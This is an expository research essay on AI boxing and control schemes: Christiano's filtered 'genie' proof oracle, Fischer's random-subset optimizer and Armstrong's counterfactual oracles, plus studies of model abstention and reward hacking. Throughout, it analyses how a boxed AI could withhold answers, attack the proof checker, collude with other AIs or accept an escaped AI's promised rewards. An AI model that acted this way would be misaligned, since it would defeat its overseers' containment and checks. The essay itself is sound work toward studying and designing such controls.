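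The chance that one conversion leaves exactly one solution is only about 1/n, where n is the number of variables, because the procedure doesn't know N and has to guess the number of constraints from about n possibilities. *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?*, by Dell, Kabanets and colleagues, gives strong reasons to think that no fast procedure can do much better. If one succeeded more than two-thirds of the time, every problem in NP would have reasonably small circuits that solve it, which most computer scientists don't believe. Christiano's odds can be much better because the owner asks genies that can solve hard problems, and their verdicts replace the guess. The limit applies to a procedure that can't solve such problems itself.

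### Why the survivor is close to random

The owner could also randomize the prefix method by flipping a coin at each step to decide whether to ask about 0 or 1 first. This favours solutions that share their early bits with few others. In the 4-bit example, 0110 is the only solution that begins with 0, so it comes out half the time, while 1011 and 1101 each come out a quarter of the time.

Correcting this would mean weighting the coin at each step toward the half with more solutions, which requires estimating how many each half contains. Delannoy and Meel (2022), in *On Almost-Uniform Generation of SAT Solutions*, trace this approach to Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, whose procedure needs on the order of n² log n questions.

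Random constraints avoid the problem, because a solution's chance of passing doesn't depend on how many others resemble it. With two constraints and three solutions, there is a 27/64 chance, or about 42%, that exactly one survives, and each of the three is equally likely to be the survivor.

For larger sets of solutions, the survivor is only approximately uniform, and Gomes, Sabharwal and Selman worked out how close it is in *Near-Uniform Sampling of Combinatorial Spaces Using XOR Constraints*. Suppose there are N solutions and the number of constraints the owner uses is log₂ N + a. Any given solution then passes all of them with probability 1/(2ᵃN). If it passes, each of the others still has the same chance of passing, so on average fewer than 1/2ᵃ of them pass with it. A solution that passes is therefore alone with probability greater than 1 − 1/2ᵃ.

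Every solution therefore has nearly the same chance of being the only survivor. If the owner draws new constraints for each attempt and discards every attempt that doesn't leave exactly one solution, each solution comes out with a probability between (1 − 1/2ᵃ)/N and 1/(N(1 − 1/2ᵃ)).

Making the solutions more equally likely takes more attempts. With a = 3, each solution's probability is between 7/8 and 8/7 of the ideal 1/N, and the owner needs eight or nine attempts on average. With a = 7, the probabilities are within 1% of the ideal, but the average rises to about 128 attempts. Christiano's figure of 80 does not include these retries. If the owner's estimate of log₂ N is slightly wrong, it is better to have too many constraints, because extra ones only add attempts, while missing ones make the probabilities less equal.

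Gomes and her colleagues used ordinary SAT solvers, which tend to return some solutions far more often than others. Many always return the same one. They proved that this bias doesn't affect their method, because the solver has nothing to choose from when only one solution survives. The same argument applies to a genie that prefers poisonous solutions. But their proof assumes that the solver finds a solution whenever there is one, and whether a genie does so depends on the incentives.

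### Letting the last message out

At the end, the owner sets the filter to pass the file itself if it is a valid proof and meets all the constraints. This is safe from manipulation only if exactly one file can pass, because if two can, the last genie chooses between them.

Gomes and colleagues check uniqueness by adding a condition that excludes the solution they found and running the solver again. If it finds nothing, the solution was unique. With a genie, the filter would have to store the first file until the second verdict, but it is supposed to erase every file. The owner can avoid this by asking a new genie for two different files that both pass, again with a one-bit verdict. A yes shows that at least two files pass, so the owner draws new constraints. A no suggests that only one does, and the owner can ask for it.

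The constraints must apply to everything the filter lets out. If the checker ignored comments in the file, for example, and the constraints applied only to the proof, the last genie could write anything in the comments. When the constraints apply to the whole file, two proofs that differ only in a variable name count as different solutions, and the constraints will normally remove at least one of them.

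The weak point is a "no" answer, because the owner has no certificate that a second solution doesn't exist. Christiano required that there be "only one message the genie can think of" that will get through. If a genie found a second solution and didn't report it, the last genie could choose between the solutions.

An owner who would rather not open the filter can still use the constraints. Once only one solution is left, the owner can ask, for each position, whether a surviving solution has a 1 there. This takes n more questions, but the owner can ask them all at once because none depends on the answers to the others.

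Writing all the questions in advance takes more questions than asking them one at a time. *Finding a Hidden Edge* (2022) considers someone who looks for a hidden item by asking whether various sets contain one. In the terms used here, someone who asks one question at a time needs about n questions, while someone who must write them all in advance needs on the order of n², even if they can use randomness to choose them. For a 1,000-bit proof, that is about a thousand questions compared with about a million.

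Letting solutions out earlier, during the second binary search, would save the owner very few questions and would give the genies many opportunities to send messages. *Approximate Model Counting* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) compares a source that only reports whether a formula has a solution with one that also returns a solution when there is one. The second gives up to n bits per question instead of one, but the paper proves that estimating the number of solutions takes about log n questions with either.

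### Fischer's random subset

The methods so far are meant to leave the AI no choice. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Simon Fischer, 2024) lets it choose, but only from a random subset of outputs that is unlikely to contain a dangerous one. The AI, which Fischer calls an Oracle, is very good at finding outputs that score well on a given test, but it may choose among them for reasons of its own.

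Let S be the set of outputs that are good enough for the owner's purpose, and let D be the dangerous outputs in S. The owner picks a number m and a random hash function, which assigns each possible output a number from 0 to m − 1. The Oracle's answer must be in S and hash to 0. Any given output hashes to 0 with probability 1/m.

Fischer's condition is |D| ≪ m < |S|, where |D| and |S| are the numbers of outputs in D and S. If m is much larger than |D|, the subset probably contains no dangerous output, since the chance that it contains one is at most |D|/m. If m is well below |S|, the subset probably contains an acceptable output, since the chance that it contains none is less than m/|S|. With 10³⁰ acceptable outputs, of which 10¹⁰ are dangerous, the owner could choose m = 10²⁰, and each kind of failure would have a probability of at most one in ten billion.

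Random parity constraints are a hash function of the kind Fischer needs. Using k of them amounts to setting m = 2ᵏ, so his method and Christiano's differ mainly in how many constraints the owner adds. Christiano's owner adds them until about one solution is left. In the example above, Fischer's would stop after about 66 constraints, with roughly ten billion acceptable outputs left. As m approaches |S|, Fischer's method also comes close to picking an acceptable output uniformly at random. He compares this with quantilization, a proposal in which an AI picks at random from its better options instead of taking the best one.

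Stopping early saves questions. Fischer's owner gets a complete answer in one round, without a binary search or a uniqueness check. But the owner must read a message that the Oracle has chosen from billions, and rely on none of the possible messages being dangerous.

In a discussion under Fischer's post, one commenter illustrated how much a small choice can matter by imagining an Oracle that writes a plan for curing cancer and has only one free choice, between two respectable database programs. One of them has insecure default passwords, so the Oracle picks it every time, and someone later steals a copy of the Oracle. Another replied that having two surviving answers doesn't let the Oracle pick the one detail it cares about, because it can only choose between two complete plans that chance has selected.

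The second commenter is right, though a choice between two random plans still gives the Oracle some influence. If half of all acceptable plans use the insecure database, at least one of two random plans uses it 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a single plan. In general, if a fraction p of acceptable outputs has some property and r outputs survive, the chance that the Oracle can find a survivor with that property is at most about r × p. For Fischer's dangerous outputs, p is |D|/|S| and r is about |S|/m, which again gives his bound of |D|/m.

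The main assumption is that few acceptable outputs are dangerous. Fischer argues that an output is dangerous because the Oracle has carefully designed it to serve some other goal, and that such outputs must be rare. In his example, very few correct versions of a program would by chance contain a backdoor that exploits an obscure compiler bug. He restricts the method to goals modest enough that most ways of achieving them are harmless, but the first commenter doubted that even ordinary plans would be safe.

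The argument gives reason to think that dangerous outputs are rare among all possible outputs, but the condition requires them to be rare compared with acceptable outputs, which may also be rare. Harder tasks have fewer acceptable outputs, which lowers the limit on m.

Nobody can count either set directly, and Fischer says he doesn't know how to choose m in practice. He suggests estimating |S| from similar but easier problems whose solutions people already know. Because a plan to take over the world is so hard to devise, he expects |D| and |S| to differ by many orders of magnitude, which would leave a wide range of safe values of m. But if no answer arrives, the owner will be tempted to lower m and try again, and an Oracle could withhold acceptable answers until m is low enough for a dangerous one to pass.

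## Reward and punishment: what makes a genie answer

Every method for rebuilding a solution from single bits relies on the genies to submit a solution whenever they can. Christiano argues that they will. The proof checker rules out a false yes, so a genie can lie only by withholding a solution. If it does, it faces destruction when it could have been released, and the argument assumes that it prefers release.

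The owner punishes every no because, from outside the box, a false no looks exactly like a true one. The owner would rather punish only lies, and one reader of *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* assumed that this was the plan, with a reward for any truthful answer and a punishment for any false one. But as Christiano told Vladimir Nesov, the owner can punish a genie for lying only if the owner can tell when it is lying. Punishing every no, which Christiano called "basically the easiest possible incentive to provide," avoids this difficulty but also destroys genies that had no solution to give.

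### The condition

Let R be the value to the genie of its reward, and P the harm that the punishment does to it. Let W be the value to it of whatever else withholding would bring about, such as a better chance that some later AI escapes. A genie that submits its solution gets R, and one that withholds it gets W − P. The genie therefore submits if

R + P > W.

Christiano put this in words: the punishment must cost the genie more than any effects after the game can make up for.

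Only the sum of the reward R and the punishment P matters, so an owner who dislikes destroying genies can use a milder punishment and a larger reward without changing the genie's choice. W is an expected value. If withholding raises the chance of some event by q, and the event is worth V to the genie, then W = qV. With R = P = 50 and V = 10,000, the genie does better by withholding once q is above 1%.

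The genie must also believe the owner. If it expects the owner to carry out the reward or punishment only with probability f, the condition becomes f(R + P) > W. Christiano thought the promise was easy to keep, because there are only two outcomes and the owner can make sure in advance that they are willing to follow through on either. timtyler warned that an AI might see through a false promise, especially if its owners gave it real-world problems to work on.

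A genie can also produce a no by not searching hard. Suppose a thorough search reduces the genie's utility by e and finds a solution with probability s. The search is worthwhile if s(R + P − W) > e, which is a stricter condition when solutions are hard to find. In Christiano's setup e should be close to zero, since the genie has no other use for its ten minutes.

### Goals that meet it

The owner controls R and P, but an escaped AI might be able to offer far more than any owner can. The scheme therefore needs a genie whose goals make W small, however much the rest of the world is worth.

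jimrandomh described the genie in the story as having lexicographic preferences, which work like the order of words in a dictionary. The genie first compares two outcomes by whether it suffers the punishment, and considers the destruction of humanity only to break a tie. No amount of destruction can then make up for being punished.

In Christiano's AI version, the AI wants its reward button pressed before its punishment button. Nothing that happens after the first press can add to W. An AI that instead wanted as many reward presses as possible might accept one punishment now if it trusted a future AI, whose escape it had helped, to press its reward button many times. Christiano therefore considered it critical that the AI care most about which button is pressed first. The only alternative he saw was to destroy all information about the AI's goals, so that no escaped AI could know how to reward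 it. He thought this might require running the AI on a quantum computer, and he called it completely impractical unless advanced AI was a very long way off.

He listed other goals that would work:

- having the reward button pressed as soon as possible
- producing the first paperclip as soon as possible, or producing one before the first "antipaperclip" appears
- any goal that depends only on a bounded period, or that stops mattering after a particular event

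jimrandomh still thought the scheme would fail because real AIs were unlikely to have such goals, even if their makers believed they did. For example, an AI that took over the universe might find an unforeseen way to undo a punishment. It could then gain from withholding an answer, which its goal had seemed to rule out.

### The paperclip maximizer

In a follow-up post two days later, Christiano examined particular goals in a simpler setting without proofs or checkers. A process X sits in a box, knows a great deal about the world, and sends a single bit at a fixed time. If it sends 1, nothing happens. If it sends 0, a powerful hostile AI escapes one month later and can take over the universe. Humans have that month to reward or punish X. He called X "slightly friendly" if humans could give it a good enough reason to send 1. This is a weaker condition than friendliness, because X only has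 to prefer human survival to one particular catastrophe, and its favourite outcome can still be terrible.

Christiano's first example was a paperclip maximizer, an AI that wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible. The humans promise to make it some paperclips if it sends 1. He thought this would almost certainly fail, because the escaped AI could also reward X with paperclips. If the humans offer a million paperclips and the escaped AI would make 10⁴⁰, X does better by sending 0 if it thinks the chance of getting that reward is above 10⁻³⁴.

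Christiano thought a hostile AI might well repay others once it was free, even though it would then seem to have no reason to. He compared the situation to the thought experiment known as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if he can tell that the hitchhiker will pay him once they reach town. A hitchhiker who would break the promise gets left behind, so it is an advantage to be someone who pays even after the ride is over. The remaining hope was that humanity, if it survived, would make more paperclips than the AI would, and Christiano did not want to stake the future on that.

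In his second example, X cares only about paperclips made within the next month. The hostile AI arrives too late to reward X, so sending 1 seems to be the only way for X to get any paperclips. Asked whether this X is slightly friendly, Christiano answered "I have no idea", because he saw two ways it might still send 0.

One involves simulations that the hostile AI could run after escaping. It could simulate X many times up to the moment of its decision, and fill the simulated world with paperclips whenever X sends 0. Inside the simulation the month isn't over, so these paperclips count. Suppose there would be 999 simulations, each with a million paperclips, and X considers itself equally likely to be any of the 1,000 copies, all of which make the same decision. If they send 0, X expects 999,000 paperclips. If they send 1, the AI never escapes, nobody runs the simulations, and X gets only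 what the humans promised.

Christiano suggested giving X a goal that covers only paperclips in the world that humans control, not those in simulations inside it, though he didn't know how hard this would be. He also suggested making each additional paperclip worth much less than the one before. In the extreme case, X cares only about whether at least one paperclip appears. Sending 0 then succeeds with probability 99.9%, and sending 1 succeeds if the humans keep their promise, so they need to be more than 99.9% reliable. The hostile AI could raise the 99.9% by running more simulations, but never to certainty. Christiano thought a sufficiently strong commitment might defeat the attack.

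The same worry applies to the AI with the two buttons. In a later note on his original post, Christiano wrote that he could not prove that such an AI would submit its solution. It might withhold it in case it was only a simulation and the real reward button would be pressed if and only if the simulated AI held back. More generally, he had no method for proving that a rational agent will do any particular thing.

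The other way X might fail is by sacrificing something for the hostile AI without expecting repayment, because the two reason alike and X treats their decisions as one. Christiano didn't know how such a compromise would work between agents with different goals. He later gave up the scheme because of this sort of cooperation between genies.

His third example was a friendly X, which might still send 0 if it came to believe that the escaped AI would treat humanity well. That belief could be wrong even if X had a proof, because X's formal definition of "well" might contain a mistake that the hostile AI could exploit. So a genie with good values can also fail the test if it is fallible and the AI asking for its help was chosen to deceive it.

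In the comments, Nesov argued that a far more intelligent AI will see consequences of any plan that no human could notice, however long they thought about it. Christiano replied that the same argument would rule out secure encryption, where designers routinely prove things about adversaries who may do anything. On this view, a critic who says the owner will lose has to find a flaw in the game, not just point to the opponent's intelligence. Another commenter liked this reply but doubted that the owner knows which game is being played. The condition R + P > W makes this difficulty more precise, because the owner sets R and P, but W depends on everything the genie knows and the owner doesn't.

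### Is a simple goal easier to build?

Even if getting a button pressed is a suitable goal, somebody has to build an AI that has that goal and keeps it. This is hardest for an AI that rewrites its own program, since each new version must have exactly the same goal as the last. In a reply under *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Yudkowsky called what people could do once they knew how to write down stable goals "a whole different topic" from boxing. Another commenter, DanArmak, thought keeping a goal fixed through self-modification might be the hardest part of building a friendly AI.

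Christiano considered the problem difficult but much easier than friendliness. A goal such as "press the button" is short and precise, whereas nobody can write down exactly what would be good for humanity. He also pointed out that the AI would want to solve this problem itself, because an AI that wants its button pressed has a reason to make sure its successors want the same.

DanArmak argued that a simple goal helps very little. Suppose people could guarantee simple goals but not complex ones. They could run one AI that has the complex goal and cannot modify itself, and a second that improves itself freely but whose only goal is to ask the first for permission before every action. If the simple goal is secure, the pair comes close to being a secure AI with a complex goal. pjeby objected that "ask for permission" includes many unstated requirements, since the second AI must not lie to the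 first, persuade it to change, or find a loophole in the word "modify". DanArmak agreed and said this was his point, because "press the button" also has loopholes, and Christiano was assuming that he could close them.

Christiano answered that any two goals people can write down precisely should be about equally hard to guarantee, and that the trouble with friendliness is that nobody can write it down. In the discussion of the follow-up post, Yudkowsky instead called goal stability the obstacle that blocks everything else. When Christiano asked whether building a reliable paperclip maximizer would already mean solving the hard part, Yudkowsky replied that his current estimate was yes.

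By then the two held similar views. Christiano had concluded in the same post that making an AI slightly friendly was basically a matter of goal stability, and only "moderately easier" than making one friendly. If so, someone using the scheme would not have to specify human values, but would still have to give an AI a goal and make sure the AI keeps it.

### Penalties for mistakes and for silence

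Christiano's filter punishes the genie equally for giving an invalid proof and for not answering. Exams and tests of AI systems can set separate penalties for wrong answers and for no answer, and the relative size of these penalties determines when guessing gives a better expected score than not answering.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and silence loses c. Someone who is right with probability p expects p − k(1 − p) from answering and −c from silence, so answering pays when

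p > (k − c)/(1 + k).

With k = 3 and no penalty for silence, the threshold is 0.75. It falls to 0.5 if the penalty for silence is 1 point, and to 0 if the penalty is 3 points. So if silence is punished as severely as error, any guess that might be right is better than silence.

In Christiano's scheme c equals k, so a genie without a proof should submit something anyway, in case it passes. This is harmless if a correct program checks every file, and it suits the owner, who wants every possible attempt. It becomes dangerous if people act on unchecked answers.

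*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This makes k and c both zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper used this kind of grading.

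They also prove that a model trained to imitate text will make some errors even if the text contains none, because it cannot always distinguish a true statement from a plausible false one. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Grading explains why later training does not remove these errors.

Their remedy is to choose a threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, with no penalty for "I don't know". Substituting k = t/(1 − t) and c = 0 in the formula gives a threshold of t. The deduction is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a correct answer earns 1 − t, a mistake loses t, and abstaining earns nothing. At t = 0.85, a correct answer earns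 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. According to the paper, the rule gives the model an incentive but not knowledge of its own chance of being right.

### Whether models follow the scoring rule

A model must know how likely its answer is to be right and compare that confidence with the threshold for answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested both abilities in 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 short factual questions. The prompts stated the rule as 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. At t = 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by never answering.

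The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the stakes did. When Moon added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average rate of abstention at t = 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. The models also declined some questions at one threshold and answered them at a higher one, which no fixed level of confidence can explain. In the worst case, 40% of a model's decisions were inconsistent in this way.

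The models might not have known how confident to be, so Moon also ran a test in which the prompt showed a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. Applying the rule then required only comparing that probability with the threshold. The models still failed, averaging 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

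These models are small, and larger ones do better. According to Moon, when Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models in 2026, all four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 each would have scored higher by always abstaining. Wording can also matter for larger models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that with one prompt, Google's Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of that prompt, the model abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

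Moon also tried having a separate program decide which answers to release. The model answered every question, and the program released an answer only if a corrected estimate of the model's confidence exceeded t. Raising t can therefore never lead to more answers. But the estimate has to be accurate. When Moon corrected it on one set of questions and used it on another, the program did worse at t = 0.75 than the simple line about abstaining. Christiano's filter avoids this problem because checking a proof requires no estimate.

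### Promises and threats in prompts

The models in Moon's study could gain only points. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered seven models outcomes that the models had preferred in an earlier test. In that test, each model chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another, and Zhou and Ackerman fitted a ranking to its choices. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices on average.

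They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the offer had no detectable effect.

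Urging the models to try hard improved their work, so they had been capable of better. Entries written with that instruction won 76.8% of comparisons against entries written without it. The models did worse when a win would fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no sponsor, even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

The last result resembles withholding because the models performed below their ability when success would have had bad consequences. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that the models had probably been trained to avoid, so the models may have been reacting to harmful text as trained, without weighing the consequences.

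Threats have also done little to improve answers, at least in one small model. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several motivating prompts on Mistral 7B. When a prompt threatened the model with a loss of money, its rating of its own motivation before the task rose from about 81 to 89, and its answers became slightly longer. Its performance score was 5.063, compared with 5.105 without a motivating prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A prompt that appealed to guilt produced a score of 5.108, and offering the model money lowered the score to 5.010, a small but statistically significant drop.

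A language model has no money to lose, and a reward described in a prompt is a weak substitute for one the system was built to pursue. Rewards during training work differently because they change the model itself, and they taught automated provers to exploit bugs in Lean. Christiano's scheme needs an AI that responds to a promise about what will happen after it answers, and the models in these experiments mostly did not. The reasoning behind R + P > W assumes an agent that pursues its goal consistently, so these results don't count against it. They do show that a system can rank outcomes consistently without being such an agent.

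### Armstrong's two oracles

The owner can also try to remove the AI's motive for manipulation without offering it a larger reward than manipulation would bring. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs that do this. As a worst case, the paper assumes that at least one possible message would lead to the AI's escape and that the AI can identify it.

A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose someone asks it what a company's share price will be in three months. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs, and the answer goes only to an automatic system. That system waits three months, compares the answer with the actual price, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after that.

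The reward is I·S(F, o), where I is 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if the oracle gets the best expected score by reporting the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 10 or 20, answering 15 loses 25 points either way, while answering 20 loses either 100 points or none, an average of 50.

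The oracle earns nothing by persuading readers to release it, because its reward is already fixed at zero whenever anyone reads its message. In the terms used above, the design makes W zero, so even a small reward is enough. The design still requires an AI that cares only about this reward and an automatic judge that the AI cannot manipulate.

The answers describe what happens if nobody reads them, which matters when predictions influence events. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company made its basic profit if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of its basic profit plus 60% of the predicted figure if people did. For a company with a basic profit of 6, publishing a prediction of 6 therefore raised the actual profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones.

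Safety requires accepting that remaining error. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have learned to predict 10.5 for the same company. Publishing that prediction would have changed the outcome to match it exactly, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

The design suits questions that events will settle. If the owners ask whether a medical treatment works, they must test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, so that the automatic system has a result to compare with the answer. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the influence that the erasure was meant to remove.

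A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its owners believe are safe. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". People read the answer, act on it, and reward the oracle according to what happens. If asked which of several shares will do best over the next week, the oracle might get a reward of 1 for naming the best, 0 for the worst, and something in between for the others. To choose a research project, the owners can fund the oracle's choice along with one picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out.

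The reward depends on later events, so the design works badly when giving an answer can make it come true. For example, a prediction that a share price will rise can lead people to buy the share, which pushes the price up.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the reward to be episodic, so that the oracle cares only about its next answer. An oracle that cared about a series of answers could give several that were harmless individually but dangerous together. Separate oracles could do the same. Suppose the owners consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. If they ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second, each can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message leads to their release.

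The remedy is to check each part of the answer, and to reward and shut down the oracle that gave it, before asking for the next part. Christiano's questions about prefixes meet this requirement when the verdict is yes, but not when it is no.

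## Genies that have no solution to give

Because the owner punishes every no, a genie with an impossible task has no honest way to save itself.

The slow version of Christiano's method destroys many genies that have no solution to give. In his example in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the owner searches for the length of the proof starting at 1 and succeeds at 10,000,000, after destroying 9,999,999 genies.

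Some of these questions cannot have a solution, because a formal proof ends with the theorem it proves and so cannot be shorter than the theorem. If the theorem takes 10,000 bits to write, the owner can start at that length and spare the first 9,999 genies, but they are only 0.1% of the total.

Recovering the content of the proof uses up more genies, because another one fails whenever the owner asks for a proof that continues with 0 and the right bit is 1. If half the bits are 1s, about 5 million more genies fail.

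With the faster method, the owner loses about 60 genies instead of 15 million. If the owner doubles the length limit until a genie succeeds and then repeatedly halves the range, finding a length of 10,000,000 takes 48 questions, and 37 of them get a no. The search for the right number of random constraints adds about a dozen failures. The owner then draws new constraints until exactly one solution survives. With three constraints more than the estimate, seven or eight draws on average leave no solution, and the owner loses a genie each time. Finally, the owner asks a genie for two different files that pass, hoping that only one exists, and destroys the genie when it fails.

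### The threat of a strike

A commenter named Jack raised the problem in the 2010 thread. He wrote that a genie told to find a one-bit proof of the Riemann hypothesis "is just screwed", and that the owner might need a punishment worse than death to prevent "mass striking".

He explained the strike after another commenter, shokwave, asked why genies that were so afraid of destruction would not all answer yes. Jack thought the genies without solutions might do that, to make people check every claim. He suspected this would make the method no better than brute-force search.

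jimrandomh replied that no extra punishment was necessary, because checking a proof is quick. Jack then saw that the owner would need only one check for each length, which is far less work than trying every possible proof. He still thought it worthwhile to punish false claims more heavily than admitted failures.

Checking even one file of each length would be far too much work for people. If 9,999,999 genies each submitted a worthless file of the length they were asked for, the files would total about 50 trillion bits, or 6 trillion characters. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 2 billion pages. A program that checked a megabyte per second would check them all in about 72 days, spending less than two seconds on any one file.

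Christiano replied that a genie without a solution "has literally no agency", because the filter reports "no" whatever the genie submits. He did not know what a strike would consist of, but saw no reason to care about one if these genies had no influence on the world. Jack accepted this.

The two had different arrangements in mind. Jack's strike requires genies that announce their own answers and people who must then choose which answers to check. He was right to want a heavier punishment for false claims in that arrangement, and a simple model shows how much difference it makes.

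### How many claims people would have to check

Suppose a genie has no solution and reports its own answer. As before, R is the value of its reward and P is the harm from the punishment for a no. Let F be the harm from the punishment for a yes that turns out to be false, and let a be the probability that people check each yes.

If the genie admits failure, it gets −P. If it claims success, it gets R when nobody checks and −F when somebody does, so on average it gets (1 − a)R − aF. Lying pays when this is greater than −P, which means

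a < (R + P)/(R + F).

If F equals P, the right side is 1, and people must check every answer. The genie faces destruction for telling the truth and nothing worse if it is caught lying, so it might as well lie and hope not to be caught. With R = 1, P = 10 and F = 100, the right side is 11/101, so checking about 11% of the answers is enough. Raising F to 1,000 lowers this to about 1.1%.

Economists describe the same trade-off in law enforcement. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, first published 1970) calculates the expected punishment, as a first approximation, by multiplying its size by its probability. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction therefore deters as much as a $100 fine that is certain. Since detection is expensive and a larger fine may cost little more to collect, a government can seemingly save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them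 more severely.

The 11% figure is too optimistic for a hostile genie for two reasons. First, the genie may value the harm a false answer does as well as its own release. If an undetected lie is worth an extra 50 to it, the owner has to check more than 61 answers in 151, or about 40%. Second, people have to read the files they check. With 2,000 questions and an 11% rate, they would read about 220 long messages from genies that want to manipulate them, which the filter was supposed to prevent.

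A program that checks every file avoids both difficulties. It sets a equal to 1 with little effort, so an ordinary false claim never succeeds, and nobody reads the files. Christiano's reply is therefore right for formal proofs, as long as the checker works.

Jack's problem comes up again whenever people have to judge the answer. A program can test a physical theory against existing data, but another commenter in the thread was unsure how anybody would evaluate a new theory. The commenter thought hacking would be hard to rule out if that required physical experiments. Each experiment would also take time and money, so the owner would again have to decide which claims to test.

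### Giving up before the search

Christiano's reply describes a genie that has already looked for a solution and found none. Before that, the genie has to decide how hard to look. If it gains nothing by withholding a solution, searching is worthwhile only when the chance of success times (R + P) exceeds the utility it loses by searching.

Impossible questions lower a genie's estimate of its chance of success, even when its own question has an answer. Suppose the owner tries one length at a time, up to a limit of a billion bits, and the shortest proof is equally likely to have any length in that range. A genie that learns every length below 10,000,000 has failed will estimate its chance of success at about one in 990 million. With R + P = 11, searching is worthwhile only if the effort, measured in the same units as R and P, is less than about 0.00000001. If the effort is greater, the genie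 gives up, even if a proof of the right length exists. Later genies reason the same way, so the owner may never find a proof.

A question with an even chance of success is worth up to 5.5 units of search effort. The faster method, which keeps halving the range, therefore gives each genie much more reason to try, and it also destroys fewer genies.

Christiano's genie has no other task, but it could still spend its ten minutes looking for a flaw in the proof checker instead of searching for a proof. If it searches for a proof, it gives up whatever chance of success it would have had by looking for a flaw.

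### Nothing left to lose

A genie that is sure it has no proof can ignore that loss. If it stays silent, it gets −P. If it submits a file that might exploit a bug, with probability b of success, it gets bR − (1 − b)P on average, which is better than silence by b(R + P). The genie therefore does better by attacking whenever b is above zero, however small.

Stigler's argument about criminal punishment explains why the punishment fails to deter the genie. If the law executes people for a minor assault as well as for murder, the threat of execution gives someone who has committed the assault no reason not to kill. Stigler writes, "Marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence." Marginal deterrence is the extra discouragement that comes from punishing a worse offence more severely. Christiano's scheme provides none, because the genie faces destruction whether it fails honestly or attacks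 the checker.

Stigler adds that convicting innocent people encourages crime for the same reason, since it reduces what a person gains by obeying the law. A genie with an impossible task is like a defendant who will be convicted regardless of the facts. It also has no reason to limit its attack, so if the bug that produces a false yes could give it control of the computer, it loses nothing by trying for both.

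The risk of a false yes grows with the number of genies that fail. Suppose each failing genie has an independent one-in-a-million chance of getting past the checker. With 9,999,999 of them, the owner should expect about ten false yeses, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. With 60, the chance of at least one is about 0.006%. Real attempts would not be independent, because similar genies would probably look for similar bugs, but the owner still has good reason to avoid creating genies that have nothing to lose.

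If the checker is perfect, b is zero and the genie has no influence, so none of this contradicts Christiano's logic. But the bugs that researchers found in Lean in 2026 show how hard it is to be sure that a checker is perfect.

### Choosing a policy in advance

About two years after the original post, Wei Dai, another member of the forum, suggested to Christiano that each genie might commit to cooperating with the others before it knows whether it has a solution, and so whether it will be a "winner" or a "loser". Christiano was replying to this comment when he wrote that the scheme doesn't work.

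Dai referred Christiano to *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, which describes a similar choice. An AI that wants paperclips learns from Omega, an extremely powerful being, that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Because the digit is odd, Omega has given it control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an AI that wants staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before either AI knew the digit, both would have wanted to agree to swap universes, so the staples AI now appears and asks for control.

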